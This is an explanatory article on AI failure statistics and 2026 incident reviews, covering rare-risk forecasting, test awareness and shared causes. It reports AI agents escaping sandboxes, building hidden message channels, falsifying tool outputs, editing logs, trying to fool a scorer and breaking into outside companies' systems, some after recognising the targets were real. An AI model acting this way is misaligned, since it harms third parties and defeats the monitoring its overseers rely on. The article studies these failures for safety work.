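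Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns too. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total test time had reached 22 times the estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure and 70 times by the 130th. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier tests are weaker evidence of how the changed software will behave. This is probably a bigger problem for language models, because retraining to remove one fault can change behaviour on unrelated requests.

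AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run millions of automated tests without waiting for flight hours to accumulate. But the formulas assume that the tests resemble actual use, which for the chatbot includes attacks that people will devise after release.

### Forecasting from the worst test prompts

A test can estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer, as well as record whether it did. Because a language model's answers vary, a prompt that it refuses once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for every test prompt and use the highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

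The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. If the highest values follow a common pattern called the Gumbel distribution, then for large n

$$\log(-\log p_n) \approx c - k\log n$$

Researchers plot the ten highest-risk test prompts on these scales, fit a straight line to find c and k, and extend the line to larger n. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³. The developer would probably see no harmful answers in this test. But the exponent halves, from −6 to −3, when n increases tenfold. If that continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3%, and the worst in 100,000 about 18%.

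Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts about sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they wrongly reassure a developer. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests.

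The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, researchers repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. They forecast whether any request would produce that word in more than half of its answers, and were right 75% of the time. Forecasts were also fairly accurate in a separate experiment that used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar behaviour.

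The main assumption is that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that customers may use it in new ways. They also tested the method only up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas popular models receive billions of requests. A line through ten points is also sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test. If most of the ten came from one template, the line would describe that template better than the overall risk.

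### Newer methods from 2026

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. This means sampling from a distribution where the rare event is common, then correcting for the difference. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, then weight each harmful answer it gives by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write those answers, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, a developer would most likely see no harmful answers and could only conclude that the rate was below 0.6%. The correction depends on the unsafe version producing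 the kinds of harmful answer that the original would, and each estimate covers only one prompt.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. It introduces a way to score estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and that still works when an estimator returns exactly zero. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method for models whose internals the tester cannot see. The researchers used it on 12 models to trigger severe overuse of computing resources and estimate how often that would happen. They point out that OpenAI's simulation of how people will use a model loses precision once a behaviour is rare enough.

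RARETRAP's estimates apply to a reference set of prompts, so a developer still has to ask whether real users will send similar ones. These methods are a big improvement because they need fewer samples, but they don't solve the problem of unrepresentative tests.

### Graders that resemble the model

Few developers can pay people to read millions of answers, so another model often does the grading. The rule of three assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it notices only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(sn), so a grader that notices half the failures doubles the limit. But if the grader and the chatbot come from the same base model and share a blind spot, s may be close to zero for those failures, and 10,000 clean results would be almost no evidence that they are rare. Models from different companies also make correlated errors, so buying a grader from another company may not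 solve the problem.

Anthropic relies heavily on its own models for this work. Zvi Mowshowitz said that Claude Opus 4.6 was "mostly evaluated by Claude". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. After some of its models had broken into outside systems during tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

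Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the reviewer is reliable. A reviewer that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Earlier searches had already found these incidents, so they may be easier to spot than any that remain.

People can check a grader by rereading a random sample of the answers it passed. If they reread 300 and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the passed answers could still be failures, by the rule of three. Planting failures gives more information for the same effort, but only about the kinds of failure somebody thought to plant.

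### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web, then decrypted the answers. The worry for safety tests is that a model behaves well only while it believes it is being watched.

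Anthropic has models examine transcripts of its automated safety tests, along with evidence of the tested model's internal activity. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness, where 6 or more means that the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. In a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the shares that the company reported:

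| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures depend on the judge, and other measures can disagree. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model's written remarks showed more test awareness than those of some recent models, but data from an automated auditing tool indicated the opposite. A high share also doesn't show how much worse the model would behave outside a test. In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2, not even its direction.

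Some evidence comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with test awareness and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. The model may therefore be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real deployments than in tests. Anthropic also offered a more benign explanation. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would run the same check on a real attacker's request.

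A model is unlikely to recognise tests at random. It may recognise mainly the scenarios with the most obvious temptation to misbehave, or it may detect a sign that every test in one simulator shares, such as an implausible company name. All the tests with that sign could then fail to reveal the same dangerous behaviour, and running more of them in the same simulator wouldn't help. If a model did recognise a random 43% of tests and always behaved well in those, the other 57% would still be informative, and the limit for 10,000 clean tests would rise only from 0.03% to about 0.05%.

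### From a small rate to many events

Testing before release can detect a failure that isn't especially rare, as the tests of Claude Opus 5.5 show. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios and says the company's testing now also covers impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. According to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, the system card reports that the model tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial tests in which the model could not complete the task any other way.

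A rate of 1.5% is easy to detect, since 200 independent runs have about a 95% chance of containing at least one attempt. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce about 1,500 attempts, and a million would produce about 15,000. In September, Mills (2026, *Scoop*) reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The Free Press Journal attributes such totals to small failure rates over hundreds of thousands of tests or more. That is plausible, but the incidents also come from real use and include many other kinds of behaviour, so nobody can calculate the total from the 1.5% rate.

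Applying the 1.5% rate to ordinary use would be a mistake, because most ordinary tasks are possible. If 1 task in 1,000 put the model in a similar position, and it reacted the same way, 10 million tasks a day would lead to 150 attempts, compared with 150,000 at the full rate. The system card for Opus 5 reports that, in monitoring of Anthropic's internal use, attempts to get round restrictions or access a service illegitimately occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 1,000 in 10 million. That figure covers a different model and a broader category of behaviour, so it doesn't contradict the 1.5% rate.

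An escape attempt can succeed only if the sandbox has a flaw. Identical sandboxes have the same flaws, so 1,500 attempts in them are not 1,500 independent tests of the sandbox. The attempts may all fail for the same reason, or many may succeed through one misconfiguration, as in the test environments that failed in summer 2026.

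## How a post-incident review finds a shared cause

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by giving tens of thousands of AI agents (models that act through software tools) a series of break-in exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

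Two reviews appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's 37-page technical report covers the intrusion, the models' training and the company's response, and draws on outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, jointly wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

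### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling such incidents. The title refers to "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", where "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, not a machine cleverer than any human. An executive order of 29 September tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the order treats the new term as covering the same technologies.

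| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit what agents can reach; prepare staff and managers to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Confirm that containment works before restarting |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public |

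According to the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant action that nobody instructed and so compromise the limits or human oversight the operator has set. A "near-miss" falls short of that but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. By these definitions, OpenAI had control incidents well before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in training reached the internet without permission in late May, and others gained administrator control of an internal service on 26 June. A failed attempt to get online on 8 May probably counts as a near-miss.

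An action does not count as "uninstructed" if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page or planting a trigger in the training data. If a few hundred poisoned documents made several companies' models misbehave at once, that would be a common-cause failure but not a control incident. The definition is somewhat unclear about agents that follow other agents. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The second agent was not the operator, and it is debatable whether it was an adversary.

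The practices are voluntary. The Vanguard USA reports that they are aimed mainly at organisations that train and test highly capable agents, especially unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

### Detection

A review starts only when somebody notices a failure and recognises that it needs a review. OpenAI staff noticed parts of this failure several times. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to ExploitGym agents leaving messages in the package repository, the internal service from which agents install software. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic made the repository unavailable.

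Responders on 5 July treated this as a security problem in the repository. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), their leaders did not know of the message board or grasp its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. The alert that led to the full review came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The information did not reach the people who needed it, as happened with the Davis-Besse warnings before Three Mile Island.

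Other companies were also slow to detect, report or confirm incidents. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model.

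A fault that only makes answers worse is even harder to detect, because nothing crashes and no outsider reports a break-in. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three infrastructure bugs that had made its Claude models' answers worse over the previous weeks. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler bug that interfered with how models chose their next word.

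Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The bugs overlapped in time and affected different hardware at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Reviewers looking for one shared cause would have found none that explained all the reports.

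### Keeping the evidence

The October practices call for operators to keep model weights, intermediate versions, test environments and time-stamped logs, including records of actions that a safeguard blocked. Without the exact model version, a reviewer may end up testing a different model with the same product name.

Preserving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the damaged repository with a clean one, which also cleared the first message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but METR and Redwood saw only one transcript from before the replacement. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model responsible for most of it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented the outside investigators from questioning it or running it again.

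Agents can also interfere with the record. METR found falsified tool outputs in more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts. In these, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. Agents also tried to delete messages and edit logs. The investigators saw no successful attempt to change the messages or the original transcripts. However, by 19 July agents had administrator access to the system that held the messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the following day. METR considers significant tampering with the messages unlikely but cannot rule it out.

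### Reconstructing what happened

Hugging Face began reconstructing the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards on commercial models hindered this work because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to build a timeline of about 17,600 events. METR's investigators had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI gave them a version without those filters.

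Neither company could identify the attack's source from its own records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Comparing the credentials connected two investigations that had begun separately.

METR and Redwood had too much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The analysis model made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR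 noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have detected them.

The review itself may have had a common-cause failure, since the system under suspicion and the system analyzing the incident used the same model. Under the October practices, published two months later, operators should have people verify key facts and should also cross-check them with models from outside the family involved. Another company's model may still make some of the same errors, so the human check is probably more important.

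The reviews also differ slightly on motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would do little to deter an agent that is investigating the scorer.

Engineers often test an explanation by making the failure happen again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop considered this especially difficult with AI, because a system may respond differently under similar conditions. A reviewer can instead measure how often the behaviour occurs. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, the reviewer needs about 3,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three. But rerunning a single agent would not reproduce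 the July attack, which depended on hundreds of agents exchanging discoveries for days.

OpenAI measured a simpler behaviour, how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of a finished product. This suggests that the test setup contributed greatly to the behaviour, though it doesn't show which part was responsible.

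### Separating the root cause from the coupling factors

Reviewers can easily mistake the flaw that agents exploited for the root cause. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator control and removed a login that many separate workloads had shared. But agents in different sandboxes could all still reach the repository, and the repository could still reach the internet. Agents found another route through it within about a day of the restart. According to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, operators following the October practices should establish the root cause as well as fix the exploited flaw.

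The two reviews identify several things that the agents had in common:

| Shared feature | What the reviews found |
|---|---|
| Model | About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Training | Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure increased during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and some earned rewards |
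| Tasks | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
| Package repository | Agents in separate sandboxes could all leave messages in it |
| Safeguards | OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests |
| Belief about scoring | Agents thought that the scorer would check how they had found each answer, which was wrong |

The unsolved tasks are the best candidate for what started the failure. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. The events in May support this explanation. OpenAI traces the first attempts to misuse the repository to training tasks that needed files the agents could not reach. Those tasks were unrelated to ExploitGym, but they were also effectively impossible.

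But impossible tasks don't normally lead to an attack on another company. The internal model's training had made it unusually persistent, and OpenAI found that the training had sometimes rewarded it for getting round obstacles in unauthorised ways. Removing either the impossible tasks or the model's tendency to get round obstacles this way might have prevented the attack, so both fit the definition of a root cause. The repository was a coupling factor because it connected agents whose sandboxes were meant to keep them apart.

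The mistaken belief about scoring was also widely shared. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task. They could have submitted those answers for full marks, but they had read the published description of the test and thought the scorer would disqualify them. They therefore spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never implemented. Copies of one model that read the same document are likely to misunderstand it in the same way.

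The share of active agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems and others heard about it. The 700 participants therefore did not decide independently to attack, and the incident was partly a cascading failure, on top of the causes that the agents shared. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so the problem was not confined to the internal model. However, OpenAI built both models and may have trained them similarly, so this doesn't show that any model would have behaved the same way.

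A reviewer would separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time. For example, the reviewer could run the same model on the same tasks without a shared repository, and then run another company's model on those tasks with one. Neither published review describes a complete set of such experiments.

A fault can also affect the checks meant to catch it, as OpenAI's 2025 account of an update to GPT-4o shows. The update, released that April, made ChatGPT so eager to please that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and rash decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that together the changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

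Standard evaluations looked good before the release, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. User approval had influenced both the training and one of the checks, which arguably made it a coupling factor. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

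### How far the same fault extends

An extent-of-condition review is a search, after one component fails, for every other place with the same fault. If a plant finds a defective valve, its engineers check the other valves of that type. An AI developer has to check other versions of the model, other models trained on its outputs, other systems connected to the same service, and earlier runs in which nobody noticed the behaviour. Anthropic did the last of these checks when it searched 481 million transcripts after its own test incidents.

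OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down every workload that used the internal model's family. It then found another version receiving little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. The delay suggests that its list of models in use was incomplete. On 25 July, it stopped training and running models derived from the one at fault. It also searched millions of past training and test runs, and found that unauthorised communication between agents had grown more serious during a training run for the internal model.

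Agents can also leave behind material that later agents exploit. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found material that the July attackers had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator control. Shutting down the original agents would not have removed this danger. Under the October practices, operators should therefore check similar agents for involvement or the same control failure, and find and remove hidden communication channels and other means of regaining access.

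A developer that cannot tell how far a fault extends may have to shut down everything. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warns that existing incident response methods may not reveal the scope of an AI incident and could lead to excessive shutdowns.

METR and Redwood could say little about how far the fault extended. Their agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR and Redwood also did not assess whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned corrections were adequate. Nor did they assess how training had produced the behaviour, so that explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

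METR did not investigate whether the internal model might eventually have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for them. This omission matters particularly for shared failures. The experiments on subliminal learning give some reason to check, since models can acquire a trait from another model's apparently harmless outputs.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment beyond the free credits, but admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some drafting decisions. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter said outside investigators should have the same access and editorial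 independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. If companies would not grant this voluntarily, the commenter suggested considering laws to require it after sufficiently severe incidents.

### Correcting the fault

A correction can remove the root cause, the coupling factor or both. OpenAI removed the package repository from the affected research environment, which addresses the coupling factor more thoroughly than the July repairs did. It is also adding two separate layers of network isolation and changing how it trains models to respond to obstacles.

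The October practices recommend checking a correction by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring it used to review past runs. Catching a known incident is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one, which may involve a different channel or agents that write less openly about their plans.

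For incidents during training, the practices add a precaution that pump engineers don't need: recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect in future. Penalising a model for whatever a monitor catches might do so.

### How nuclear operators share the lesson

American nuclear operators must by law report certain common-cause failures, including those in which a single cause disables two independent channels of a key safety system, or at least one channel in each of several such systems. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on licensee event reports, a plant normally has 60 days after discovering a reportable event to submit a written report. The operator must describe the cause of each failure, the planned corrections and any similar earlier events known at that plant. It must also give the manufacturer and model number of every part that failed, so staff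 at other plants can check for the same part.

Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory use these reports and industry equipment records to maintain a database of common-cause failures for the regulator. For each event, they classify the cause and the coupling factor, using categories such as design, manufacturing quality, maintenance, operation and environment. They record how many similar components the group contained and how badly each was affected. They also grade how close together the failures occurred and how confident they are that the cause was shared.

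The International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has operated since 1998, does similar work across countries. It includes events in which a shared cause impaired two or more components, even if none failed completely. It classifies each component as failed, degraded, showing early signs of trouble, or working. For a group of four emergency generators, an entry might show one failed, one degraded and two working. Participating organisations can see the detailed records, while the public gets summary reports.

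Classifying the Hugging Face incident this way would require deciding what counts as a component. The attack involved about 700 components out of tens of thousands if each agent counts as one, or two components if each model does. The reviews don't give the exact number of agents exposed to the same conditions, partly because OpenAI withheld some quantities as commercially sensitive. Without that number, readers cannot calculate how often such agents would misbehave.

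### Searching records of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies largely on news reports. An entry typically gives a date, a description, the alleged developer and deployer, the people or organisations harmed, and links to the reports. Some entries also name the AI system or classify the technical failure. Readers can therefore often find two incidents involving the same developer, but it is much harder to find two products with the same base model because an entry may name only the company that sold the product.

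The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria that cover, among other things, the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model and the task. This gives a reporter more room to describe a technical cause than a typical news story does. But only seven are mandatory, so a report can meet the minimum without identifying the base model or every supplier.

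Unlike the nuclear databases, neither format has a standard field for the coupling factor. Suppose Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3, the two models with almost identical wrong answers, each caused an incident. A search by developer would return two unrelated entries. A shared dataset or testing contractor would be even harder to find unless someone had mentioned it in the description.

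ExecutiveGov reports that the NIST workshop recommended common formats for incident reports and stressed the need for detailed records of models, data sources, infrastructure and outside dependencies. The October practices call for companies to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, explaining the agents' unsanctioned actions as well as the damage. A developer that made a dependency table before release could attach it to such a report so that readers could search for other systems with the same base model, dataset or supplier.

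## Failures through shared suppliers and infrastructure

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. All four developers used the same contractor, Irregular, whose test environments had internet access that the developers did not know about. The failure went unnoticed for about six months. It is probably the best-documented common-cause failure among rival AI developers.

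Irregular, a company founded in Tel Aviv in 2023, has about 35 employees, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting. An AI executive quoted in the article said it is not surprising that competitors ended up with the same supplier, because few organisations can test the security of the most advanced models.

### Six runs out of 141,006

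In the tests, a model plays an attacker in a capture-the-flag exercise. It has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and OpenAI both told their models that they had no internet access. Both companies also turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure what the models could do without them.

The first public account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran before the package registry removed it.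 The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The rate in Irregular's faulty environments may have been higher, because some of the other runs may have used other environments. Irregular's own figure is fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR. In them it discovered a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. That brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. The company's later, much larger search found no others as serious.

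| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first disclosure |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack, which had a different cause |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records, stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three incidents |
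| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| First week of August | Meta confirms an incident |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its account |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents |

Press reports differ on some of these details. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, which is right for Google but not for Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* says Anthropic's Mythos model attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, but Anthropic identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.7.

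### Who noticed first

Anthropic noticed the problem first, but only because OpenAI's disclosure of a different problem, involving Hugging Face, had prompted it to check its own tests. Anthropic told Irregular, which then told the other developers, contacting OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its testing partners had identified the incidents involving its models, which is consistent with Anthropic's account.

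Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, according to Antena 3. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google heard about its incidents at the end of July. None of the three AI developers is known to have found the problem in its own records first.

### One cause, several incidents

Irregular, the contractor, wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the public disclosures concerned "the same underlying issue" and were not "materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to a single test scenario, for which its engineers had invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real website's domain. Some models attacked that website.

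Critics objected to this description in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." He accused Irregular of using wordplay to obscure the deeper problem. Irregular had not said how many incidents there were.

Both descriptions can be partly right, because one cause can produce many events. A power cut that stops ten hospital ventilators gives an engineer one fault to find and a doctor ten patients to check. By September the four developers had reported nine break-ins: four by Anthropic's models, three by Google's, and one each by OpenAI's and Meta's. These may have affected fewer than nine organisations. Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain, and Opus 4.7 found signs there that other AI agents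 had already got in. If all four developers' models attacked that domain, the nine break-ins affected about six organisations.

Irregular's claim about a single scenario does not fit Anthropic's evidence, however. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario, and that the January incident involved another challenge in the same contractor's environment. The name clash explains only one of the four:

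| Model | What went wrong in the exercise |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target shared a name with a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model pursued a solution that involved publishing a package on a public registry |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable |

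The routes to the internet also differed. One environment had a direct connection, while in another the model found credentials that let it connect. In the other two, it could connect through other machines in the exercise. The incidents therefore shared a cause only in the broad sense that nobody had made sure every route to the internet was closed. If Irregular had corrected only the company name, it would have prevented one of Anthropic's four incidents.

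Google's incidents fit the single-scenario explanation better, because one scenario could have produced all three break-ins. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini guessed a password to break into a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It then searched the web for that name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories, and used them to enter two more systems.

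Woodward also complained that Irregular gave several explanations for the name clash. The company cited a human oversight, said that the domain was not widely known, and warned that somebody may register a matching domain after engineers have designed a test. The domain's obscurity is a weak explanation, because a registry lookup finds an obscure domain as easily as a famous one. Repeating the lookup before each test, as Irregular now proposes, would catch newly registered domains, but it would not close an open network connection.

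### What the models contributed

The open connection allowed the models to attack real systems, but it did not determine how they responded to signs that those systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, yet continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The internal research model stopped after recognising a real company, but it had already broken in.

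In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to model misbehaviour. It later revised that view, and its investigators now describe biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which investigators restarted a model partway through the original transcript and changed what it could see. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replies acknowledging that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. It stopped using the original route only when told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

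Investigators also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system, but the model's output during the incident had clearly noted this at only about 1% of steps. The model could recognise the evidence but tended not to while pursuing the task.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether access was permitted. In replays, it acted against the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made little difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Clearly stating which systems were off limits might have prevented these attacks even with the network open.

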